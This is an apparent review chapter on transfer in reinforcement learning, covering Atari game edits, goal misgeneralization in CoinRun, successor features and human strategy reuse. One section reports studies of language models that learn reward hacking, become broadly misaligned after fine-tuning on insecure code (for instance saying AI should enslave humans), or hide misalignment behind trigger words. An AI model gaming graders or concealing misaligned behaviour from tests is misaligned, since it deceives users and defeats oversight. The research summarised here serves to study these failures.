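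The performance change does not measure transfer, because it compares a player with its own earlier performance rather than with an untrained agent. Random play is a rough substitute for the untrained agent. By that comparison, IMPALA's score of 76 in the red version of Breakout, against 1 for random play, shows strong positive transfer, even though it is far below IMPALA's earlier score. In Bank Heist, Boxing, Frostbite, Kangaroo and Seaquest, IMPALA fell from above random play to no better than random, so its training gave it no initial advantage in the modified versions.

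### Agents that see objects

One possible remedy is to give the agent a list of objects instead of an image. ScoBots (successive concept bottleneck agents) start from the objects on the screen, work out relations such as the distance between two of them, and use those relations to choose an action. The ScoBots in this comparison used decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no tests, instead of a neural network. They lost less than 30% of their advantage on 9 of the 15 games, and in Pong they did as well against the lazy opponent as against the normal one.

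Some of that stability reflects ScoBots' low scores in the original games. They scored 21 in Breakout, where PPO scored 391, and 116 in Amidar, where PPO scored 1,052. They scored 0 in both versions of Kangaroo, which makes the performance change undefined. They also lost nearly all of their score in the easier versions of Frostbite, Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man. Their Boxing result needs checking, because the appendix lists the same score and confidence interval for them in Boxing and Bowling.

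Information about objects was not enough by itself to help an agent handle the easier game. Another agent received the position, outline and type of every object from two consecutive frames, and a neural network trained with PPO chose its moves. It beat the normal Pong opponent by 19 points but lost to the lazy one by 20, a worse result than any of the agents that worked from images. Its input gave the ball's position as numbers, so it did not need the opponent's paddle to find a small ball on a cluttered screen, but it had still learned to depend on the opponent.

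Delfosse and colleagues also tested agents whose input was a simplified picture of the objects, though these had trained on only 40 million frames. Versions that discarded colour kept almost all of their score when the fighter in Boxing or the paddle and ball in Breakout turned red. This is expected, because the edit barely altered their input. They did badly when the edit changed how the game worked, and none scored any points in Seaquest without enemies or in Kangaroo without hazards. In the Game of Hidden Rules, object-centric input usually helped agents transfer what they had learned, but in Atari games it protected them mainly from changes in appearance. Delfosse and colleagues interpret their results the same way.

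Other researchers have since used HackAtari to test new designs. *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests an agent built on several existing vision models, and an ordinary PPO agent, on all 25 combinations of five paddle colours and five brick colours in Breakout. Testing every combination can show whether an agent fails with one particular colour or with any change. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests agents that represent objects by their relations to one another instead of by absolute position, and trains them on 13 games with five seeds each. *JAXtari* (2026) introduces a faster version of the Atari environment in which researchers can edit the games directly, which should make it faster to train agents on many variations instead of only testing them there.

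### Transfer or fast relearning

A serious weakness of the comparison between people and agents is that only people could learn from the modified games. The agents' weights were frozen, while people had 15 minutes to notice what had changed, try things out and adjust. People's scores therefore combine what they brought from the original game with what they learned in the modified one. The effect of this learning could be large. Gershman and co-authors, who recorded how people learn several Atari games, found that people can learn to play well within minutes, while the best agents of the time needed hundreds of hours.

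The researchers averaged the scores with an interquartile mean, which makes the two harder to separate because it leaves out the worst quarter of each person's games. A person's first game after the switch is the closest to a zero-shot test, and if it went badly, it probably fell into that quarter.

Some of people's improvement may also have come from another 15 minutes of practice with the same controls. Everyone played the original version first, and nobody played it for a second recorded session instead of the modified one. People also had information that the agents lacked. Before playing, they read a description of the game's objective, scoring and controls, and they knew they would have to identify a modification. An agent that had only collected rewards in Kangaroo had no way to know that the point of the game was to rescue the baby.

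Even so, the agents' scores fell after edits that removed dangers or changed a colour. This shows, without any comparison with people, that their strategies depended on details of the original games that good play does not require. The human scores add evidence that the edited games were playable, and in several cases easier, for someone who understood what to do. They do not show how much better people are at zero-shot transfer, because the study did not measure zero-shot transfer in people. The title's claim about human intelligence goes further than the experiment can support. Delfosse and Blüml list the study on its project page as a preprint presented at two workshops in 2025.

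The researchers logged every action and reward in the human games, so they could compare each person's last game on the original version with their first on the modified one. A control group that played the original twice would show the effect of practice. The matching experiment for the agents would continue their training on the modified game and record a learning curve. Fifteen minutes of play is 54,000 frames, less than 0.03% of their original training, and few agents would learn much from so little. With longer training, an agent that scores nothing on its first attempt may still turn out to have learned something it can reuse. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling found that DQN learned a new mode of a game considerably faster when it started from a network trained on another mode with regularisation, techniques that discourage a network from fitting its training too closely.

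## Agents that carry a substitute goal into a new setting

The Pong agents that relied on the opponent's paddle lost the ability to return the ball. In goal misgeneralization, by contrast, an agent keeps its skill but uses it to pursue the wrong goal. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which Langosco and colleagues deliberately produced this failure in the platform game CoinRun.

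### CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play a game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else earns points. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't do well by memorising a sequence of moves. The researchers trained the agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test levels, they put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

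An agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them, so the success rate means little without a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple program that kept moving right and sometimes jumped got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the entire difference of 3.63 percentage points. In one level they show, the agent repeatedly jumps against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Langosco and colleagues compared their trained agents with an agent that couldn't see the coin and found that the trained agents missed it less often, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

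When just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agents were much less likely to run past it in the test, and higher percentages helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a replication in which the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a training level, which was enough for the agent to handle coins placed anywhere in a level. Both experiments kept the reward the same and only added levels in which getting the coin was different from reaching the end.

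This remedy doesn't always work so quickly. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right-hand corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. Placing the cheese anywhere within a larger area around the corner during training helped, but the agent kept relying on location until that area was quite large.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the CoinRun agent without giving it any reward in the new levels. Their proprietary algorithm uses unrewarded play in 50 levels with moved coins to produce two candidate reward functions, which here corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person picks the right candidate by comparing two pictures, and the agent trains on it for another 100,000 steps. This agent got the coin in 71.70% of the test levels, compared with 65.42% for a version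 that pursued the average of both candidates, with no human choice. Armstrong and colleagues claim in their subtitle to have solved goal misgeneralisation, which is too strong because the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The comparison also omits the obvious alternative, an agent trained with a few randomly placed coins.

### Why the training reward cannot separate two goals

Let R be a reward for touching the coin and R′ a reward of the same size for reaching the right-hand end. In the training levels both events happen at almost the same moment, so a run earns the same total under R and R′. More training on those levels therefore can't settle which goal is the right one, and a perfect training score is no evidence either way. Under the definition that Armstrong and colleagues use, an agent misgeneralises its goal when its strategy is close to the best one for both R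 and R′ in the training environments, but only for R′ in the test environments.

The learner's inductive bias, its tendency to arrive at some solutions before others, determines whether it learns the real goal or a substitute. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to pick up substitutes that are easier to learn than the real goal, either because they depend on simpler features or because they come up more often. A game called Keys and Chests illustrates the second reason. Only opening a chest earns reward, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

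It is sometimes unclear whether the agent has made a mistake. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow objects, since the training reward was consistent with both.

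The substitute goal is also hard to identify. "Run right" and "go to the wall" both describe what the CoinRun agent did, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it kept going. Yet the agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to those estimates. The critic and the part that chose the moves had learned different substitutes for the coin, so an experimenter who looked only at the critic would have named the wrong goal.

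### Predicting the goal from the training history

If inductive bias decides which goal an agent learns, it might be possible to predict the goal by measuring the bias. Brown and Young (2026) tried this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using 298 agents trained on one goal or on two in succession. Each agent saw an image of a randomly generated 8×8 maze and had to find an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step, and the attempt ended after 200 steps. Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible goals. Each stage of training lasted 3 million steps with a single goal, and in some stages the maze also held a distractor, a different object that gave no reward.

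Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, if either. They used 276 pairs, with 100 attempts for each. Some objects had a colour or a shape that had never been part of a goal. Although training did not directly constrain such choices, the agents were mostly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, similar to a chess rating, and fitted the scores to three-quarters of that agent's results. The scores then predicted which object the agent would favour in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

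Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. The cross had the most influence of any feature, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the least. Earlier goals also clearly affected behaviour. For example, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still went after blue objects and diamonds. The second stage contained no blue diamonds, so going after them never reduced the agent's reward, just as running right never reduced the CoinRun agent's reward in training.

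The result was different when the two goals shared a feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross became more strongly attracted to red, but learned much less about crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross.

Brown and Young's predictor, which they call latent policy gradients, stands in for the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes. Let w be those ten numbers and let φ be a list that has a 1 for each feature an object possesses and a 0 for the rest. The object's value is v = φ·Sw, where the matrix S lets some features change faster than others and lets training on one feature affect another. The predicted chance that the agent goes to the object, when there is nothing else to go to, is eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). Simulated training on a goal adjusts w until the goal's value reaches a fixed level, 1/τ. In mazes without distractors,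 the result is approximately:

w(new) = w(old) + [(1/τ − φ·Sw(old)) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

The numerator is how far the goal's value falls short of 1/τ, and the rest of the expression divides that shortfall among the features. The second stage of training starts from the numbers the first stage produced.

A simplified example shows how this accounts for the results. Suppose all features are equally easy to learn and don't affect one another, every feature's value starts at 0, and training raises the total value of a goal's features to 1.4. After training on a red diamond, red and diamond are worth 0.7 each. A red cross is already worth 0.7 because it is red, so the second stage adds only another 0.7, split equally between red and cross. The agent ends with 1.05 for red, 0.7 for diamond and 0.35 for cross. Cross would be worth 0.7 if the agent had trained only on the red cross, or if its first goal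 had been a blue diamond, because the red cross would then have started at 0. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. An animal that already expects food after one signal learns little about a second signal that accompanies the first. Brown and Young took some inspiration from a classic model of such learning.

They fitted S, τ and a starting value for w, 57 parameters in total, and compared the predictor with simpler ones. The errors below are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far predicted probabilities are from observed ones and equal 0 when the two match exactly.

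| Predictor | All agents, used for fitting | Training histories left out of fitting | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.378 |
| Uses only the last goal | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Uses all goals but ignores their order | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.185 |

Latent policy gradients did well in the first column, given that no predictor that adds separate values for colours and shapes could have scored below 0.125. Including an agent's earlier goal clearly improved the predictions, but including the order of the goals made little difference except when extrapolating from one stage to two. In clear-cut cases among the agents used for fitting, the method identified the favoured object 87.71% of the time. This fell to 79.03% when Brown and Young excluded attempts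 that reached neither object, which is the better test of whether the method can predict an agent's preferences.

The experiment covers one kind of network, one learning algorithm and one family of mazes. Each agent had a single seed, although the many similar training histories partly compensate. The predictor also depends on a complete list of the features that might matter, and on the assumption that their values add up. Brown and Young could write the list because they had designed the objects. They hope to extend the approach to training large language models, where nobody has such a list and where fitting the parameters to hundreds of separately trained models would be very expensive.

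### Language models that learn to game a grader or write bad code

The reward in CoinRun was correct but fit more than one goal. By contrast, language models sometimes train on tasks with a faulty grader, which can give a high score to an answer that doesn't do what the task was meant to require. Exploiting such a fault is called reward hacking. Training then rewards the exploit directly, which may also affect how the model behaves on other tasks.

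*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) uses the term emergent misalignment for cases in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated ones. One of the cases it lists is *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025), which found that models trained to game harmless tasks became misaligned elsewhere. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) as evidence that a similar spread happens under reinforcement learning.

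Betley and colleagues' own experiment, first reported in February 2025, used supervised fine-tuning, so the model had no grader to exploit. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with insecure code and no mention of the flaw. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests. They also asked it eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and another copy of GPT-4o judged about 20% of the answers to be misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original model gave no misaligned answers.

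To narrow down the cause, Betley and colleagues trained control models on secure code, on compliance with harmful requests, and on the same insecure code but with the user asking for it, for instance to teach a class. None of these models showed similar misalignment. The last control is the most informative, because that model learned to produce the same code. Betley and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in the intent the examples imply, since a model that inserts flaws without being asked is deceiving the user, while one that supplies them for a lesson is helping.

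The second control also shows that the insecure-code models' misalignment was not just a failure to refuse harmful requests. These models usually still refused openly harmful requests, while the models trained to comply with such requests did not show the same broad misalignment.

Betley and colleagues distinguish this harmful behaviour from goal misgeneralization because it is diffuse and doesn't serve any identifiable goal. A CoinRun agent reliably runs right, but a model that gives bad medical advice in one answer and praises a dictator in another has no obvious goal. The training is ambiguous in a similar way in both cases, though. Examples of insecure code are consistent with both a narrow rule about code and a broad tendency to do harm, and nothing in the examples favours the narrow rule. Graham and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues (2026) that the broad solution is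 easier for a model to learn. Langosco and colleagues similarly propose that an agent might learn to run right because that is easier to learn.

A rival explanation is that the training damages good behaviour the model had learned earlier. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues for this from the internal workings of three related versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a programming model from Alibaba. Betley and colleagues tested the base version of that model, which had not yet been trained to be helpful and harmless. It answered every question with code, so they reworded the questions as parts of a small web application. The model gave misaligned answers at a high rate after training on insecure code, but not after training on secure code. Damage to earlier safety training can't be the whole explanation, since this model had none. But Betley and colleagues point out that code to display "join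 my cult" on a web page is both insecure and misaligned, so it is hard to say whether anything has spread beyond the original task.

### Attempts to limit the spread

Stopping training early would be the simplest remedy, but in an experiment by Betley and colleagues, models did not fully learn the narrow task before they became misaligned. The researchers checked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct every ten training steps. Models trained on secure and insecure code began to differ in the code they wrote before about step 40 and in their misalignment after it, but their coding performance kept improving past that point.

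Diluting the harmful examples worked better. Betley and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues (2025) found misalignment only when at least 75% of the training examples were insecure code. Wang's team also reduced misalignment considerably by training an affected model on a fairly small number of harmless examples, even ones from a different subject. Wang's team and others have traced the problem to patterns of activity inside the network, including one they call a "toxic persona". Suppressing such patterns during training can substantially reduce the misalignment.

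A model that passes the usual tests after such treatment may still be misaligned. Betley and colleagues had already trained models that were misaligned only when a certain word appeared in the user's message. Dubiński and colleagues (2026), whom Brown and Young cite, later warned that common remedies can leave misalignment hidden behind such triggers.

### Objections to the language-model results

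The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the format of the questions and answers. In a second experiment, Betley and colleagues trained new models on 14,927 number sequences that GPT-4o had produced under an instruction to be evil, leaving out the instruction. These models gave the most misaligned answers when the questions had the same layout as the training examples. The insecure-code model also gave more misaligned answers when it had to write them as data or as pieces of a program. It still gave misaligned answers to plain questions 20% of the time, so the behaviour is not limited to the trained format, though it may depend largely on it. Because of this dependence, tests that use plain questions can underestimate how often a model will give misaligned answers when its work resembles its training.

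The number sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666, which might have carried the misalignment. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a similar experiment in which the researchers removed every answer containing any of 34 such numbers. The misaligned model that produced the sequences could still pass on its misalignment, so filtering out suspicious content isn't reliable protection.

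Betley and colleagues found the effect nearly absent in weaker models, but at rates of about 20% in GPT-4o and 50% in the newer GPT-4.1. Size is not the only factor, because other researchers found the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters. They trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, and found misalignment rates of up to 40%. In most of the model families they tried, larger models were more affected. A small effect in older or smaller models is therefore weak evidence that the effect will be small in newer ones. Betley and colleagues caution that answers to their questions may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice.

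The most serious objection is to the training data. Few developers would fine-tune a model on thousands of examples of sabotage, and other language models wrote at least part of nearly all the datasets. When Wang and colleagues used incorrect answers written by people, the model became broadly misaligned but also tended to become incoherent, which makes the result harder to interpret.

Graham and colleagues answer part of this objection with examples that a company might plausibly choose. They trained GPT-4.1 on sets of 50 to 200 questions and answers. One set explained economics from a right-leaning point of view and another from a left-leaning one, both in dry academic prose without false claims. The models' answers moved in the corresponding direction on criminal justice, the environment and even holidays and food. Their answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are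 relaxing, and their scores in school mathematics barely changed. The pattern also appeared in Google's Gemma-3 and with multiple-choice questions, which need no judge. It persisted when the researchers mixed in ordinary training data, but weakened when they rewrote the same answers in the usual tone of a chat assistant.

They also tested the original model without fine-tuning. Putting five of the training examples in the prompt moved its answers in the same direction, but less than fine-tuning did. The model evidently already associated views on economics with views on other subjects, and fine-tuning strengthened the association.

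Some of their figures don't fit the idea that a model simply adopts the ideology of its examples. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original model scored 0.09 for extremity on questions designed to draw out far-right views and 0.11 on the far-left equivalent. Training on right-leaning economics raised these scores to 0.28 and 0.31. The model became about as willing to express far-left views as far-right ones, so part of the change may be a general loss of moderation. Graham and colleagues' examples also came from a stronger language model, so their results show that harmless data can produce the effect, but not that data written by people would.

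## Reusing old strategies when the reward changes

A person who has learned Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes, can immediately play it for a different goal, such as finishing with the lowest possible score. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) pointed out that the game-playing networks of the time could not do this. This case differs from that of the CoinRun agent, which pursued the wrong goal because its training never separated two goals, since a person playing Frostbite for a low score knows exactly what the new goal is.

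The networks failed because DQN stores the value of each action as a single number, which combines what the action is likely to lead to with how much those results are worth. If their worth changes, the number is out of date, and nothing in it shows which part to correct. Lake and colleagues call this kind of learning model-free. A model-based agent instead learns how the world responds to its actions and plans with that knowledge, so it can make a new plan for a new reward. But planning in a complicated world is slow, and Lake and colleagues review evidence that people combine the model-free and model-based approaches. Researchers have also developed two methods that make an agent more flexible without requiring it to plan everything from scratch.

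### Giving the agent its goal as an input

One remedy is to include the goal in the agent's observations, so that a single network learns a strategy π(a|s, g) for many goals g. Researchers call such an agent goal-conditioned. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind trained such agents in XLand, a large collection of simulated three-dimensional worlds and games.

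A goal in XLand consists of simple statements about the current state, such as "the player is holding a purple sphere" or "the player can see the opponent", joined by "and" and "or". The agent earns a reward of 1 at every step when its goal is true and 0 otherwise. It observes the world from its own viewpoint and receives the goal, but it does not observe the reward, so during a test it can't find out by trial and error which states earn reward and has to work from the goal.

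After training on 700,000 games, the agent scored some reward in every test level that a person could solve, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag, which it had never played. Another 100 million steps of training on a new task, about 30 minutes of computing, could drastically improve its performance, while agents trained from scratch on the same tasks often failed completely. This comparison is stronger evidence of transfer than the test results, since an agent can score some reward without playing well.

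Stooke and colleagues also changed the agent's goal in the middle of an episode, and its score barely changed. The agent's choices depend on everything it has observed so far, including the earlier goal, so it could easily have kept pursuing that goal. In 2021 this was a notable answer to the Frostbite challenge. People now routinely change a language model's goal partway through a task, since these models take their goals as text, though the models don't always follow the change.

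XLand does not fully reproduce the challenge, because its agents had practised a huge variety of goals, while someone who learns Frostbite may have played only for points. The agents' goals also had to be combinations of the available statements about the current state. A goal such as touching every object exactly once depends on past events, so no such combination can express it unless the state records past contacts.

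### Successor features

The second remedy keeps the agent's old strategies and calculates what each would earn under the new reward. It requires a reward of the form:

r(s, a) = φ(s, a)·w

Here φ is a list of features, such as the amounts of wood and stone that an action collects, and w is a list of weights, one for each feature. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. A new objective changes w but not φ.

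For each strategy π, the agent learns the discounted total of every feature that it can expect after taking action a in state s and following π from then on. These totals are the strategy's successor features:

ψ(s, a) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …]

The value of the action under that strategy follows directly:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] = E[φ₀·w + γφ₁·w + γ²φ₂·w + …] = ψ(s, a)·w

The last step works because w is the same at every moment, so it can be moved outside the sum. Successor features separate what will happen, described by ψ, from how much it is worth, given by w, whereas DQN's value combines the two. An agent can learn ψ with much the same methods as Q, except that it predicts several totals instead of one.

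With several stored strategies π₁, π₂ and so on, the agent calculates ψᵢ(s, a)·w for every strategy and action, then takes the action with the highest value. This is generalised policy improvement (GPI). *State2vec* (2019) credits Barreto and colleagues (2017) with proving that the resulting strategy does at least as well on the new task as any of the stored ones, provided that the values are accurate. It can also do better than all of them, because the agent repeats the comparison in every state and can switch strategies partway through.

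Suppose an agent collects wood and stone. It can go left to find 10 wood, right to find 10 stone, or down the middle to a fork where it can take only one of three piles: 8 wood, 8 stone, or 6 of each. Strategy A comes from a task in which only wood counted, w = (1, 0), and strategy B from one in which only stone counted, w = (0, 1). The table shows how much wood and stone each strategy would collect after each first move, ignoring discounting.

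| First move | ψ for A | ψ for B | Value if w = (3, 1), A and B | Value if w = (1, 1), A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | 30 and 30 | 10 and 10 |
| Middle | (8, 0) | (0, 8) | 24 and 8 | 8 and 8 |
| Right | (0, 10) | (0, 10) | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 |

If wood is now worth 3 and stone 1, the highest value in the list is 30, so the agent goes left. That is the best possible choice, since the mixed pile would earn only 24, and the agent makes it without any training on the new task.

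If wood and stone are worth 1 each, the agent goes left or right and earns 10, although the mixed pile would earn 12. Neither old strategy would take the mixed pile, so the middle path appears to be worth only 8. The guarantee still holds, since 10 is as much as A or B would earn, but no stored strategy suits the new objective. An agent that started at the fork would choose correctly, because it compares the piles directly there. At the usual start, the agent chooses wrongly because ψ is calculated as if the agent will later follow one of its old strategies.

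### What the method needs

The reward must be a weighted sum of suitable features, which someone has to choose or the agent has to learn. In the edited version of River Raid, where shooting a fuel depot loses points instead of earning them, a feature that counts depots would let the agent express the change as a single new weight. The agent also needs the new weights. If nobody supplies them, it can estimate them by linear regression on a sample of rewards. Amatya, Ren and colleagues (2025) note in *Successor Features for Transfer in Alternating Markov Games* that this takes a fraction of the data that ordinary Q-learning needs.

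The world's dynamics must also stay the same. For the mountain car that faces the other way, every stored ψ would predict the result of the wrong movement, and no choice of w could correct that.

The old strategies have to be varied enough for the new task. According to *State2vec*, GPI can end up far from the best strategy if all the earlier tasks differ greatly from the new one. In the wood and stone example, the mixed pile is best whenever both weights are positive and neither is more than 1.5 times the other. A third strategy, trained with w = (1, 1), would cover that whole range. Even when its reward penalizes shooting depots, the River Raid agent could still shoot them if none of its old strategies avoided them.

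Reusing a strategy is safer when the reward changes only slightly. Amatya and colleagues show that if two tasks' rewards never differ by more than δ at any step, any strategy's total discounted reward differs between them by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The best strategy for the old task therefore earns at most 2δ/(1 − γ) less on the new task than the best strategy for that task. With δ = 0.1, this limit is 2 when γ = 0.9 but 20 when γ = 0.99, so even small changes can matter when an agent values the distant future.

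### People who reuse earlier solutions

The Atari comparison could not show how well people transfer a strategy before learning anything about the new task. Two experiments on changing rewards come closer to showing this, and they also test how people transfer strategies.

Tomov, Schulz and Gershman (2021), in *Multi-task reinforcement learning in humans*, gave participants a task with two successive choices, several features and a reward function that changed. The two steps matter because, as in the wood and stone example, a person may know where an old route leads without considering where else it could lead. They compared people's choices with four kinds of algorithm. One reused earlier strategies through successor features and GPI. Another learned a single value function across tasks, so that similar rewards led to similar values. The other two were ordinary model-based and model-free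 learning.

After three exploratory experiments, Tomov and colleagues ran a large, preregistered confirmatory experiment. They concluded that participants who learned the task reused earlier strategies in new situations. Limiting the conclusion to these participants is reasonable, since someone who never found a good strategy has none to reuse, but it means the result doesn't describe everyone who took part.

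Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues (2025), in *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*, analysed data from 38 people who played a simpler game, with a single choice per trial, in a brain scanner. On each trial, participants saw the prices of three kinds of gem and chose one of four cities. Each city held a fixed number of each kind, which participants had to discover, and the profit was the number of gems multiplied by their prices. The prices were w and the gem counts were φ.

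City 1 held 120, 50 and 110 of the three gems, city 2 held 90, 80 and 190, city 3 held 140, 150 and 40, and city 4 held 60, 200 and 20. The profits were:

| Prices | City 1 | City 2 | City 3 | City 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: 1, −1, 0 | 70 | 10 | −10 | −140 |
| Training: −1, 1, 0 | −70 | −10 | 10 | 140 |
| Training: 1, −2, 0 | 20 | −70 | −160 | −340 |
| Training: −2, 1, 0 | −190 | −100 | −130 | 80 |
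| Test: 2, −1, −1 | 80 | −90 | 90 | −100 |
| Test: −1, 1, 1 | 40 | 180 | 50 | 160 |
| Test: 1, −1, 1 | 180 | 200 | 30 | −120 |
| Test: 1, 1, −1 | 60 | −20 | 250 | 240 |

City 1 or city 4 was always best in training, while city 2 or city 3 was always best at the test prices. Each of the six blocks began with 32 training trials, followed by 20 test trials mixed with 16 more training trials. Participants saw the results of their training choices but not of their test choices, so they could not learn from experience how well a city did at the new prices. Between blocks, the researchers reassigned the gem counts to different cities and changed the order of the gems.

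The test trials distinguish three explanations of people's choices. A planner who knew all the gem counts would switch to cities 2 and 3. Someone who reused earlier solutions would choose whichever of cities 1 and 4 was more profitable at the new prices. Someone who merely repeated old choices would also stay with cities 1 and 4, but would ignore which was more profitable.

The prediction for reuse depends on the researchers' extra assumption that people keep, or at least consult, only the gem counts for cities that proved best in training. When there is only one choice to make, ψ is just a city's gem counts, so an agent that had stored the counts for all four cities would find the best one, like the agent that started at the fork.

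People made the best choice in 83% of training trials. In the test, they stayed with city 1 or 4 in 69% of trials, where random choice would give 50%. When they did, they picked the more profitable of the two 93% of the time, so they were not simply repeating earlier choices. They earned an average of 147 points per test trial, compared with about 77 for random choice. Always choosing the better of cities 1 and 4 would have earned 165, and always choosing the best city overall would have earned 180.

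Participants in this game therefore lost only 10 or 20 points on any test task by reusing old strategies. Hall-McMaster and colleagues acknowledge that people might have considered all four cities if more had been at stake. They also found that about half of the participants matched the predicted pattern fully and the other half only partly.

On the last test task in the table, choices were evenly split between city 4, the better old solution, and city 3, the best one. This suggests that people may have been planning while ignoring the third gem, rather than reusing old solutions. That gem's price was always 0 in training, so they had little reason to remember how many each city held. A planner who considered all four cities but ignored the third gem would choose cities 1, 4, 1 and 3 on the four test tasks, which matches reuse on the first three and gives the best answer on the last. Hall-McMaster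 and colleagues say their design can't distinguish reuse from planning with an incomplete or poorly remembered model. They also note that the split fits a value function learned across tasks, which Tomov and colleagues found in a minority of their participants.

The brain recordings provide some further evidence of reuse. The researchers trained a program to identify which of the four cities a person's brain activity corresponded to, so chance was 25%. During test trials, the program assigned the better old city an average probability of 28.1% based on activity in a visual region, and 25.9% based on activity in part of the prefrontal cortex. Both figures were higher than those for the city that was actually best. The visual signal was also stronger in people who reused the better old city more often. But the researchers found no sign of the gem counts, which people would need to calculate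 ψ·w. The recordings are therefore stronger evidence that people prioritized old solutions than that they evaluated them by calculating ψ·w.

A longer task could help separate reuse from partial planning. *NiceWebRL* (2025), which presents software for running people and RL agents on the same tasks, describes one such design by Carvalho and colleagues. They used a simple grid and Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, and placed a test object where participants could see it from the best training routes. A person who had learned the layout could go directly to the object, while a person who remembered only successful routes would not know how to reach it.

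### Two players with opposed objectives

A new reward is harder to handle in a competitive game because it also changes the opponent's goal. Amatya and colleagues extended successor features to turn-based games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They tested the method on a five-by-five grid where a robber tries to reach an exit and a police officer tries to stop him. The features include the robber's distance from the officer and from each of three exits, and giving weight to a different exit creates a new task.

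Their rule is more cautious than GPI for a single player. For each possible move, the robber finds the lowest value that any stored pair of strategies assigns to the officer's most damaging reply, then chooses the move for which this value is highest. Amatya and colleagues report that the method worked on new tasks without further training. When started from a wider set of positions, it also succeeded more often and found more efficient paths than the methods they compared it with.

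The theoretical guarantee is weaker than they suggest. They write that the new strategy will do no worse than any stored strategy, but their inequality compares it with the minimum of the stored values. If two old strategies would earn 10 and 2 in the new game, it guarantees only 2, less an allowance for estimation errors, whereas GPI for a single player would guarantee 10, with a similar allowance. The stored features also assume that both players will continue as they did in an earlier game. The robber's rule allows for a hostile reply to the next move, but an officer with a new objective may also behave differently for the rest of the game.

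### Unequal transfer between quiz targets

Transfer between two tasks can be much easier in one direction than the other, even when the tasks differ only in their rewards. Silva, Boussouar and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Coverage and Difficulty in Reinforcement Learning for Quiz Composition*, trained agents to assemble quizzes from a bank of multiple-choice questions. The agent starts with a random quiz and repeatedly replaces it with one that is similar or dissimilar in topic or in difficulty. Its reward is the improvement in the quiz's match to a teacher's target. The agent stops when the match reaches 0.85 out of 1, or after 100 replacements.

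A uniform target spreads the questions evenly over all topics and levels of difficulty, while a biased target concentrates them on a few. Silva and colleagues trained agents for one target and tested them on another, using university mathematics questions and four RL methods: DQN, A2C, SARSA (a relative of Q-learning) and A3C (which runs several copies of an actor-critic learner in parallel). The table gives the average match, with the average number of replacements in brackets. The last column gives the best match that an exhaustive search of 10,000 quizzes found.

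| Training target → test target | DQN | SARSA | A2C | A3C | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform → biased | 0.756 (100) | 0.791 (100) | 0.800 (83) | 0.775 (95) | 0.888 |
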